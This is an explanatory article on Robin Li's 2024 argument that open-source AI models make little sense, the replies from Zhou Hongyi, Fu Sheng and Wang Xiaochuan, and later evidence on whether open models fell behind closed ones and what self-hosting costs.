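# The 2024 dispute between Robin Li and Zhou Hongyi, Fu Sheng and Wang Xiaochuan over open-source AI models

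## What did Robin Li say against open-source models?

In April 2024 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, told his staff that there was little point in releasing large language models openly. Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360, Fu Sheng of the app developer Cheetah Mobile and Wang Xiaochuan of the AI start-up Baichuan publicly disagreed, and Chinese technology media reported the exchange as a quarrel. They disagreed over whether a model that anyone can download can keep up with one that its developer keeps private, what each costs to run, and how to fund the next one.

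### Baidu, Ernie and the word "open"

Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese) co-founded Baidu in 2000 and in 2024 was its chairman and chief executive. Baidu made most of its money from advertising. In the second quarter of that year, online marketing in its core business brought in 19.2 billion of its 33.9 billion yuan in revenue (Baidu, 2024). On the results call, transcribed in Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2024), Li said the cloud unit had revenue of 5.1 billion yuan, nearly 9% of it from generative AI. That puts generative AI revenue at roughly 450 million yuan, far less than advertising, but AI revenue was growing while advertising revenue shrank. Baidu sold access to its own model, so it might lose potential customers to models they could download for free.

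That model was Ernie (Wenxin in Chinese), a large language model, which is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. In March 2023 Baidu launched Ernie Bot, a chatbot built on it. Ernie Bot was China's first answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which is not available on the Chinese mainland. By April 2024 it had more than 200 million users and 85,000 business clients, Li said in a speech covered in South China Morning Post's *Baidu claims 200 million users for Ernie chatbot*. He also said that day that Ernie was answering over 200 million API calls daily (requests that a customer's software sends to a model on someone else's computers), and that each answer cost Baidu 1% of what it had cost a year earlier (Yicai, 2024).

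Ernie's quality is harder to judge. Confino (2023) reported in *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'* that when Baidu released version 4.0 in October 2023, it said the model could compete with GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest. The South China Morning Post mentioned that users had mocked or doubted such claims. Ernie also had many competitors at home, with more than 200 Chinese models by late 2023. TechNode (2024) noted that Kimi, a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot AI, was chasing Ernie Bot in traffic, and that Alibaba, 01.AI and Wang's Baichuan had already released models openly.

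Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it behaves. The developer of an open-source model publishes the weights so that anyone can "download, inspect, and modify" them (Fortune, 2026). The developer of a closed-source model keeps them private and lets others use the model through an app or an API.

In software, "open source" means something else. Linux comes with source code that people can read, so a programmer who finds a fault can correct the line and share the correction with everyone. Model weights can't be read and corrected line by line, and most developers who publish them hold back the training data. Strictly, then, many "open-source" models are only open-weight, though Li and his opponents still called them open source. Llama, the family of models from the American company Meta that Li repeatedly mentioned, does not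 meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Meta also required companies with over 700 million monthly users to get a special licence for Llama 2.

### Four speeches, April to September

Li gave the first speech inside Baidu on 11 April 2024, and it contained most of what he would say about open-source models that year. Liu (2024) reported it for the news service Yicai the next day in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*. The news flash in Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* used in its headline the phrase that others went on to repeat, 大模型开源意义不大 ("open-sourcing large models has little point"). TechNode translated the phrase as "make little sense" and described the speech as a memo.

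Five days later, Li presented three toolkits for building on Ernie to outside developers at Baidu Create, the company's conference in Shenzhen. He had told his staff that closed models would stay ahead, but he now made the stronger claim that "open-source models will increasingly lag behind", in the translation given by Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* (2024). This was his most testable claim of the year, because he was predicting that the gap would grow.

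On 4 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Li complained that people were confusing opening a model with opening code. He also tried to shift the argument to whether models, open or closed, had applications. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2024) quoted him in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* as saying that "a foundation model without applications is not worth a penny" (没有应用的基础模型一文不值). In November 2023 he had already called the constant rebuilding of foundation models a waste of social resources. In Shanghai he granted that the "war of a hundred models" had helped China catch up but said that it had wasted a great deal of computing power.

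The fourth text is a question-and-answer session with employees, which Sina Technology obtained and published on 11 September. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) has a full English version. One questioner suggested that open models were narrowing the gap and might destroy the business of companies with closed ones. Li replied that ability was only part of the comparison, and talked about efficiency instead. He also said that closed models should, strictly speaking, be called commercial models.

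### The five arguments

Li never numbered his arguments, and he often ran two or three of them together in a sentence. Taken apart, they are these.

1. *Outsiders cannot improve a model as programmers improve Linux.* A Chinese proverb has it that when everybody gathers firewood the flames rise high, and Li told his staff that open models are not like that. Meta invites people to contribute data and code to Llama, but Meta develops it. In July he gave the reason in more detail. Whoever downloads a model gets "a bunch of parameters", in the translation in Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024), and must still do the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and the safety training. Even with the source code, the downloader does not know how much data of which kinds went into the weights, and so cannot pick up the work where the developer left it. In the April speech as TechNode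 reported it, Li blamed openness for the difficulty of explaining why a model's numbers came out as they did. That can hardly be his meaning, since a closed model hides its parameters altogether. More likely he meant that publishing the numbers does not explain them.

2. *The best models are closed, and the gap will grow.* In April Li said that the strongest foundation models in both China and the United States were closed, which he took to be a lasting state of affairs. His reason for expecting the gap to widen had to do with small models. Baidu made its light versions of Ernie by cutting down the flagship, Ernie 4.0. At the same size, he said, such a model does much better than an open one, and at the same quality it costs less. So whoever owns the best large model also gets the best small ones. In July he put it in terms of size: an open model is weaker than a closed one with as many parameters,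 so to catch up it needs more of them, and then every answer takes more computing and more time. His example was Baidu's own work on tools for writing novels, where he said the share of usable text rose as the team went from an open model to a light Ernie and then to Ernie 4.0.

By September, Li was predicting that the differences between models of every kind would increase. He argued that models still had a lot of room to improve, so success would depend on who could keep investing for years or even more than a decade. He dismissed test scores that made models look about equal. He said developers guess the test questions and prepare for them, and he did not let his own technical staff compete for rankings. He also said a six-month lead was enough to win if a company always kept it, and that such a company might hold 70% of the market while a rival held 20% or 10%.

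3. *A shared commercial service uses its chips better than a self-hosted model.* The expensive part of using a model is inference, the running of the trained model to answer requests, and it needs costly chips (GPUs). A chip costs its owner the same whether it is busy or idle. Baidu's customers all send their requests to the same machines, which Li said were in use more than 90% of the time. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines (self-hosting) has only its own requests to fill them with. "If no one is using it, how is the cost shared?" he asked in September.

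Li also used Linux to make a point about cost. He said that someone who bought a computer had already paid for the computing power, so choosing free Linux over Windows saved money. With a large model, the expense is the computing power, which an open model does not include. In July he had added that a company that modifies an open model ends up with a stand-alone copy, which misses later improvements to the original and cannot share computing power with anyone.

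4. *Only a closed model earns the money that pays for computing power and talent.* "Closed source has a real business model", Li told his staff in April. It brings in money, and money brings in chips and people. In September he widened the point to research costs, which the customers of a commercial model share among themselves just as they share the machines. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) summed up his view in June: because a model takes so much investment, it is hard to turn an open one into a profitable venture.

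5. *One more open model from Baidu would add little.* This one is about Baidu's own decision. It comes from a report of 12 April by the Chinese outlet Kuai Technology, which tidb狂热爱好者, in *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, relayed to a forum for database engineers. Baidu's people had argued fiercely over the question when they launched Ernie in 2023, Li said. They kept it closed because they expected the market to have more than one open model anyway, so that one more or one less from Baidu would not matter much. Baidu reversed the decision in 2025.

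Li's second, third and fourth arguments support each other. Shared machines make the closed model cheap, which attracts customers, and their money pays for the chips and people that keep the model ahead. The fifth argument fits poorly with these because it depends on other firms continuing to pay to build models and give them away, which they should find hard to afford if the fourth argument is right.

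Li said in July, and again in September, that open models have value in academic research and teaching, where people can use them to study how large models work and to form theories about it. But he denied that they suit most business uses, where a company has to be more efficient and cheaper than its competitors. He did not object to open-source software in general, since Baidu itself publishes PaddlePaddle, an open-source framework for building AI systems. Caixin noted that Baidu's platform for developers also offered open models alongside Ernie.

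### Slips in the reporting of his words

Wallstreetcn's English version of the September coverage almost certainly overstates the number of daily calls to Ernie tenfold. In it, Li says that customers call Ernie over 6 billion times a day and that it generates over a trillion tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). On the results call of 22 August, less than three weeks earlier, he had said 600 million calls and, again, over a trillion tokens. Calls are unlikely to have grown tenfold while the amount of text they produced stayed about the same. Chinese counts large numbers in units of a hundred million, and six of those are easy to mistake for six billion. The smaller figure also fits the earlier counts of 50 million calls a day in late 2023, 200 million in April and 500 million in early July. If it is right, Li could spread his costs over only a tenth as many requests as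 English readers saw.

Other reports also misstated Ernie's figures. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) gave July's 500 million as daily users, whereas Sina Technology gave it as calls. In August, *Ernie Chatbot Use Soared 12-Fold in First Half, Baidu's Robin Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reported a million tokens instead of a trillion, which would mean hundreds of calls per token.

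The other September error changes what Li predicted. Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*, wrote for the business site TMTPost that Li expected the gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT to widen. A reader would think that the head of Baidu had conceded the race to the Americans. In the transcript, Li was asked whether any barriers between large models remained, and he said nothing about China falling behind. He mentioned OpenAI only to say that when new models match GPT-4o on test sets, this does not show that they are closing in on OpenAI's best. Later in the answer, he told his staff that whoever keeps investing will pull away from everyone else. That forecast was about "different models", and he didn't mention their nationality.

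## What did Zhou Hongyi, Fu Sheng and Wang Xiaochuan answer?

Zhou answered within two days, Fu gave his fullest answer in July, and Wang may not have answered. Zhou and Fu also accepted some of Li's case.

### Zhou Hongyi: small models and a company's own data

Zhou founded 360, which funds its security software largely through advertising. On 13 April 2024, a day after the first reports of Li's speech, he spoke at the Harvard College China Forum. According to Caixin, he called the claim that open models are inferior to closed ones "nonsense", and many people took this as a reply to Li.

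Zhou reportedly added that Baidu had grown by using open-source software, and that open models would catch up within one or two years. These two remarks are less certain than the rest because neither appears in 360's sixteen-point summary of the speech, 360 Tech Engineering's *Key Takeaways from Zhou Hongyi's Speech at the 27th Harvard China Forum*. The summary also omits the word "nonsense" and any mention of Baidu, so 360 may have left out the rude parts. The point about Baidu's origins would not have weakened Li's argument much, since he did not object to open-source software. The forecast, if Zhou made it, contradicts Li's prediction that open models would fall further behind.

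Most of the summary is about model size. Zhou said OpenAI was betting on more data, more computing power and larger models, and that China was on that path too but needed time. He said models could also become small enough to run on computers, phones and cars, and he expected a company to end up with dozens of specialised models, each solving one problem. He conceded that open models were not yet at the level of GPT-4, but said a company that picked one direction and strengthened an open model with its own data could beat GPT-4 in that area. His example was 360's security model, which he said was far better than GPT-4 at detecting attacks automatically, though the summary gives no test results for this.

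Zhou answered Li's claim about ability by changing what the models had to be good at. Both men could be right, if closed models were better overall and adapted open ones were better at particular jobs. But Baidu's customers could adapt a model too, with the toolkits that Li presented three days later. Zhou's argument therefore needs a further reason for a company to adapt an open model instead. Fu later gave one, which was that a company might not want to hand its data to Baidu.

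Zhou also said that a specialised model does not need a trillion parameters. He said one with tens or hundreds of billions could run on consumer-grade chips, which would cut the cost from hundreds of millions of yuan to a few hundred thousand or less. His claim is plausible for the smaller models but doubtful for the larger ones. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with ten billion parameters needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, and the best gaming card of 2024 had 24. A model with a hundred billion needs about 200 gigabytes, or nine such cards. Zhou did not address Li's point that a company's own chips stand idle for much of the day, though a company may not mind if the hardware is cheap enough.

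On 31 July Zhou returned to the subject at 360's security conference in Beijing. "360 strongly supports open source", he said, according to TMTPost's *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models*, and he did not want a few companies to keep large models to themselves as a source of profit. That day 360 made its security model, a set of six models, free to customers who bought its standard products, which is different from making it open source. The models had to work with 360's other security software, and 360 did not intend to sell them separately.

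Zhou defended charging for general models. He explained that conventional software has a roughly fixed cost and costs nothing to copy, so a company could give it away and earn money from advertising. A large model costs money every time it answers, so he thought it reasonable for developers to charge by the token. Li had used Linux to make nearly the same point, that the expense lies in the computing power.

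360's products that summer show why Zhou could hold both views. Its new AI Assistant let users choose among models from 15 Chinese providers, including Baidu and Baichuan, and its AI office tools came with a membership at 216 yuan a year. 360 had a general model of its own but also depended on other companies' models, so it stood to gain more from models being plentiful and cheap than from their being open. When a reporter suggested that 360 was only "wrapping" other people's models, Zhou replied that providers build APIs because they want others to use them.

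He was still arguing for specialised models in November. By then he was also saying that Chinese companies lagged behind American ones mainly in computing power, because of limits on chip technology, according to Yicai's *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path* (2024). Small models would suit companies with less computing power.

### Fu Sheng: good enough, and on the customer's own machines

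Fu spent five years at Zhou's company, then called Qihoo 360, and led the development of its main security product, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fu Sheng*. In April 2024, soon after Li's speech, he reportedly called open source the best route, though it is unclear where he said so and in what words. His July remarks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Li also spoke, give a much clearer picture of his views.

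TMTPost's report opens with Fu calling paid closed models a "stupid tax". The Chinese is very likely 智商税, literally "IQ tax", slang for money people lose by being gullible. Li seems to have used the same expression that month when he called open-source models an "intellectual tax", according to TMTPost's later article *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. If so, Fu was probably answering Li with his own insult.

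Fu was referring to companies that spend millions a year on licences and API fees for a showpiece their employees can't use. His complaint is more about badly chosen projects than about closed models. A company that downloaded an open model and never found a use for it would also have wasted money, though less. Fu's position here was close to that of Li, whose speech at the same conference also stressed applications.

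Fu disagreed with Li more directly about whether outsiders can help improve a model. He granted that a model is not source code but said that "many hands make light work", which may well be a translation of the firewood proverb that Li had rejected. He said researchers and small companies try the models in many places and together form a huge feedback network, like an army of ants. He pointed to speech recognition, where open-source work had long been strong. His argument is a reasonable answer to Li's claim that people who cannot read a model's parameters cannot improve it, because a user can report where a model fails without understanding why. However, Fu did not say who would pay to train the next version.

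Fu also made some concessions. He said he was "not entirely inclined towards the open-source camp" and that no open model had surpassed GPT-4 in overall capability. He thought closed models might be slightly better because of the money and people behind them, which is also Li's explanation for their lead. Fu disagreed with Li about the size of the lead and how it would change. He expected neither kind to get far ahead, and said an open model was already sufficient for many of Cheetah's customers.

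His reason was that the most advanced models were improving more slowly. Developers had relied on the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as they get more computing power and data. Fu thought shortages of electricity and data were starting to limit these gains, and he took the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign of trouble. A slowdown would give small open models time to catch up and give companies like his time to build products on them. Li assumed that models still had a lot of room to improve, and this difference explains much of the disagreement over the gap.

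Fu's remaining argument was about data, and he had made it at greater length on 7 June, on Cheetah's first earnings call since 2021. Cheetah was turning from consumer apps to business customers. It had recently acquired OrionStar, a service-robot maker founded by Fu, and wanted to build applications for companies on models installed in their own private systems. A Bank of America analyst asked why anyone would still want that when cloud companies were cutting their prices, in some cases to nothing. Fu answered, in the Chinese portion of MarketBeat's *Cheetah Mobile Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), that the larger a company is, the more it worries about its data, and that using a shared model means sending it internal documents, some of them sensitive. Developers had already collected what was on the internet, he said, so a company's internal data was an important further source for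 them. He added that installation was cheap, since a couple of servers were enough. Cheetah's first system for answering questions about housing funds had taken a long time to build, he said, but the second customer had it in two or three weeks.

If he was right about his customers, Li's argument about busy chips does not apply to them, because a company that will not send its documents to a shared service cannot benefit from it, even if it costs less per answer. Caixin found two users who had reasoned this way. Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, thought closed models too expensive and too risky. By the end of 2023 he was running an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, which he found as accurate as closed ones. Xue Dong, an associate professor at the East China University of Science and Technology, weighed cost and privacy before his team built a counselling chatbot from open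 models, one of them Baichuan's. Two cases chosen for a magazine feature can't show how common such users were. Keeping documents in-house also doesn't strictly require an open model, since a developer can install a closed one on a customer's machines if the two agree on terms.

Cheetah had an obvious interest in open models, and could hardly have afforded the long spending race that Li described. Fu told investors that it was fine-tuning nearly all the leading open models to give customers a choice, at little added cost and without large purchases of chips. It rented the chips it needed for training. It had also trained its own 14-billion-parameter model from scratch. Even this modest programme was expensive for a company of its size. In the first quarter of 2024 Cheetah had revenue of 190 million yuan, of which 81 million came from "AI and others", a category that included its robots. Its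 operating loss before share-based pay grew from 42 million to 66 million yuan in a year, mainly because of its spending on models.

### Wang Xiaochuan: a position from before the quarrel

Wang reportedly held that open and closed models complement each other and that most companies could use open ones. He is not known to have replied to Li's speech. His view probably dates from 2023, when Baichuan was pursuing both kinds of model, and reporters seem to have paired it with Li's remarks later.

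Wang Xiaochuan's documented remarks are less pointed. In about August 2023, four months after he founded Baichuan, he told the media that the United States had clearly embraced open-source large models, while the situation in China was still uncertain. He added that the race at home was still on, so companies other than the giants had a chance. Li Jingya reported this for Jiemian News in *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*, some eight months before Robin Li's speech. Wang had previously competed with Baidu as head of Sogou, China's second-largest search engine.

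Wang's position is clearer from Baichuan's actions. In August 2023 the company was testing Baichuan-53B, a closed model with 53 billion parameters, for business customers. On 6 September it released Baichuan 2 openly, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters that companies could use commercially for free, Yuan reported in *Chinese AI startup Baichuan announces open-source Baichuan 2*. Some versions stored each parameter in 4 bits, which shrinks the larger model to about 6.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary gaming graphics card. Giving away the small models while selling the big one fits the idea that open and closed models complement each other, and it doesn't contradict Li's claim that the best models are closed.

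The release is relevant to Li's complaint that outsiders cannot continue a developer's work. Baichuan also published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at stages during training, and promised a technical report on the training. With these, outsiders can study how the model developed and continue training from an earlier checkpoint. Li would still have been right that a description of the training data is no substitute for the data, but how much outsiders can do depends partly on how much the developer publishes.

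### Alibaba's answer on money

Zhou and Fu barely addressed Li's argument that only closed models earn the money for chips and talent, which raises the question of who would pay for the open models that 360 and Cheetah wanted to use. The clearest answer in 2024 came from Alibaba, which by then had released several versions of its model Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen in English).

Soon after Li's speech, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's open-source work on the model, wrote on WeChat that openness had helped to sell it. He said the developers who downloaded it were "mainly the core engineers at our potential customers". Cao quoted him in *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models*, an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Lin also said that users had given his team a lot of feedback, the same benefit Fu described in July.

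Caixin noted that Alibaba hoped its open models would promote its cloud business, which rents out computers. If computing power is the main expense, as Li said, a company that sells it has a reason to give the model away. Renting also weakens Li's argument about idle chips, because customers can run an open model on Alibaba's shared machines instead of buying their own. Baidu also had a cloud business and could in principle have made the same choice, but it had Ernie's sales to protect.

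Lin acknowledged that Meta and the French start-up Mistral led among open developers. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that month that Chinese firms were "possibly two years behind" the best American ones. On 28 April Alibaba released its largest open model so far, with 110 billion parameters, and reported results comparable to Meta's Llama 3-70B on many tests. Its open models had by then passed seven million downloads, according to Futu's *Tongyi Qianwen launches the largest open source model with 110 billion parameters*, though the downloads were free and so indicate interest rather than income.

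### How the press made it one quarrel

Li had spoken to his own staff, Zhou to an audience at Harvard and Fu to a business site three months later. Reporters brought these remarks together. After Sina Technology ran a headline on Li's speech, TechNode (2024) reported the story in English, drawing on Caixin's Chinese report. On 25 June Caixin published a long feature on what it called one of the great debates in Chinese technology. The feature opened with Zhou's "nonsense" remark, followed directly by Li's views. Caixin said only that people widely saw Zhou's remark as a response to Li, but readers of later retellings could easily miss that qualification.

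TMTPost covered Fu, Zhou and Li in separate articles. The article on Fu has the "stupid tax" in its first sentence and his doubts about the open-source camp only further down. In September, TMTPost listed Li's statements since November 2023 in chronological order, putting his earlier complaints about the number of Chinese models beside his criticism of open ones. These are different complaints, because there could also be too many closed models.

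Caixin's feature also sorted companies into sides, placing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two start-ups, ModelBest and 01.AI, on the open side with Alibaba. 01.AI, like Baichuan, already belonged to both sides. The company, headed by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had reached a billion-dollar valuation on the strength of an open model, but in May it introduced Yi-Large, a larger, closed model for businesses, as Fortune (2024) reported.

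Neither side seems to have raised the misuse of released models. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals to help with an attack, and the developer can't recall the copies. Zhou, whose company sells security products, came closest. On 31 July he named malicious use of AI as one of two challenges for cybersecurity, and in an interview the same day he spoke of risks in the models themselves (Ma, 2024, *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*). But he was talking about AI in general, and he offered 360's security model as the remedy. Fu's remarks on data security were about customers' documents.

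Other people in China were discussing open models as a safety question that year. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a discussion among Chinese scholars about whether developers should release the most advanced models. One of them, Xue Lan, wanted to encourage open source, again for a commercial reason: large companies could profit from applications. In March 2024, experts published an informal proposal for a Chinese AI law that would have exempted some open-source models from many of its requirements.

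## Did open models fall behind, and do they cost more to run?

On most measures, the gap between open models and the best closed ones did not keep widening after Li's speech, but open models have not stayed level for more than a few weeks. Whether they cost more to run depends mainly on how heavily the machines are used.

Li claimed that the most capable model was closed and that its lead would grow. Fu's claim that an open model was already sufficient for many of his customers could be true even if Li was right on both points.

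### Which model is best

In December 2026 the best model the public could use was closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared models on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models from different years. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337.

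The clearest exception came soon after Li spoke, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score and treats two models as level when the difference is not statistically significant. By that rule, Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

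Li had said that the strongest models in both China and the United States were closed, but this stopped being true in China. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it appeared in October 2026 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of coding, science and other work. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. So no closed Chinese model beat it, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

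These comparisons leave out unreleased models. American developers probably have better models than the ones they sell, so the real lead of closed models is likely longer than any figure below.

### Has the gap grown?

For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public.

| Open model | Weights public | Days behind |
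|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 |

The figures rise and then fall. Amazon's Ergo, an open American model released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind, but it was weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its lag isn't the gap between the best open and closed models.

Li predicted in April 2024 that open models would keep losing ground, shortly before they caught up. His prediction was reasonable at the time, because open models had gone more than a year without matching GPT-4. Epoch AI counts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 in May, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. By July, Llama had drawn level with the leading model.

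The table puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, a longer lag than its reputation would suggest. OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024, so the table seems to match R1 with the preview rather than the finished o1 of December. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI judged in January 2025 that R1 rivalled o1 itself at a thirtieth of the cost, which would make the lag less than seven weeks.

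Measuring on release day also understates how far behind open models usually are, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next good open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI averaged the gap over every day from January to late May 2026 and got four months. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months. The gap may have widened slightly, but Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, and the earlier one was uncertain by about two months either way. The 2026 average is six months under a stricter rule that requires an open model to beat the older closed one outright.

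Points on a test scale swing even more than days:

- On 30 April 2026 the best open models, one of them Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had 54 on the Intelligence Index and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). That is a gap of 6 points.
- On 17 June the gap was 9 points, in the data that yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, collected.
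- In October it was 12 points, and Artificial Analysis expected the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to cut it to 3, as the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reported.
- By 4 December, after new closed releases, it was back to 11 or 12, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Artificial Analysis revised the index during the year, so these gaps are only roughly comparable. The gap can also appear to close or open depending on the dates chosen, and the press reported both that autumn. *美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (阮, 2026) relayed to Chinese readers a Bloomberg report of 5 October that the American lead over Chinese models had shrunk to a record low of 3%. According to 佘, the same readers were asking whether Chinese models were finished.

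The evidence on Alibaba's Qwen is thinner. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max scores 150, close to Kimi K2.6's 152 and well short of GPT-5.5's 158. In August Alibaba announced the much larger Qwen 3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and later released it openly, according to 央视网's *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), a report from Chinese state television.

Li responded to such numbers by saying that developers prepare for the tests, and he was at least partly right. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. It also found that the gap was smallest around R1's release, so by this measure it has widened since early 2025. Epoch AI likewise warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers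 work harder to raise scores on the public ones.

Li's prediction that open models would "increasingly lag behind" has mostly failed. The gap between open and closed models was longer when he spoke than it has usually been since. The best evidence for his prediction is that the gap widened modestly after January 2025 on tests that are hard to prepare for. He could also point to his later remark that a six-month lead is enough to win if a company always keeps it. Closed models as a group have kept a lead of roughly two to ten months, depending on the measure, but no single company has held it throughout.

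Zhou reportedly said that open models would catch up within one or two years. If he meant with GPT-4, the standard he used in April 2024, they did so in about a month. If he meant with the best closed model at the time, they caught up briefly in the summer of 2024 but were 6 points behind in April 2026, when his two years ended.

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, could explain why the gap neither closes nor keeps growing. A developer that relied on it could follow the leader closely but would find it hard to overtake. American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation and have tried to block it. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the accusation, because Moonshot improved its model after the Americans had strengthened their defences. He also repeats Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from its new design. But one release can't settle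 the matter, since Moonshot could have collected answers earlier or found a way round the defences.

### Good enough for what?

Fu argued that a company whose task stays the same only has to wait for open models to catch up, and his argument has grown stronger with time. An open model can probably now do whatever a closed one could do last winter, and a company that sorts invoices or answers questions about housing funds may not need anything newer.

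Open models took longer to catch up on harder work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they thought Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do many of the coding and office tasks that had made Anthropic rich. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4.

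In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. That supports Zhou's case for small models on ordinary hardware. The measurements above compare models as their developers released them, so they don't test his larger claim about open models that a company strengthens with its own data. The Chinese display maker BOE did what Zhou recommended by training an open model further on its production data. Its factories now use that model to find and repair faults in screens, but BOE hasn't shown that a closed model would have done worse.

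A lag of a few months matters in jobs that get harder as other people's models improve. Li made this point about business, and computer security is an even clearer case. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months. Defenders may not want a model that is half a year behind, but attackers can do a lot with one. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

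### What an idle server costs

Some invented round numbers show how Li's argument about idle chips works.

Suppose a server costs 40 yuan an hour, busy or not, and can produce 10 million tokens an hour at full load. A million tokens then cost 4 yuan divided by the server's utilisation, the share of its capacity in use.

| Utilisation | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 million | 4.4 yuan |
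| 33% | 3.3 million | 12 yuan |
| 10% | 1 million | 40 yuan |

If a commercial service charges 12 yuan per million tokens, self-hosting is cheaper when the company uses more than about 33% of its server's daily capacity, or 80 million tokens a day. An office that uses its server only eight hours a day would have to run it at full load the whole time to break even. At 10% of daily capacity, self-hosting would cost more than three times the commercial price per token.

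A service with 90% utilisation spends 4.4 yuan on the server and charges 12, and the difference can pay for research. A real company with its own server would also have to pay for staff and maintenance, which raises the break-even point. That point is easier to reach if the company rents the server and can return it at night.

Li's point is stronger now than it was in 2024 because the best open models are so large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Just storing them takes 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, enough to fill the memory of nearly sixty 24-gigabyte gaming cards. Few companies have enough requests to keep that much hardware busy.

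### Open models on shared machines

All of this is an argument against running a model alone at low volume, not against open weights. A cloud company can download the same model and serve it to thousands of customers at once, which keeps its machines as busy as Baidu's, and it did not have to pay for the training.

Li seems to have overlooked this, or at least he didn't discuss it. In September 2024, after saying that Ernie produced over a trillion tokens daily, he asked, "How many calls or tokens can an open-source model claim in a day?" (Wallstreetcn's translation). By August 2026 Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion a day. Cloutier and colleagues noted that this was twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The whole market had grown enormously since Li spoke, so the comparison with Ernie is weak evidence about Baidu,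 but Fireworks' volume shows that open models can attract heavy use.

State television reported that within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch, requests came close to the limit of Moonshot's machines, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Moonshot hadn't yet published the model's weights, so nobody else could serve the extra demand.

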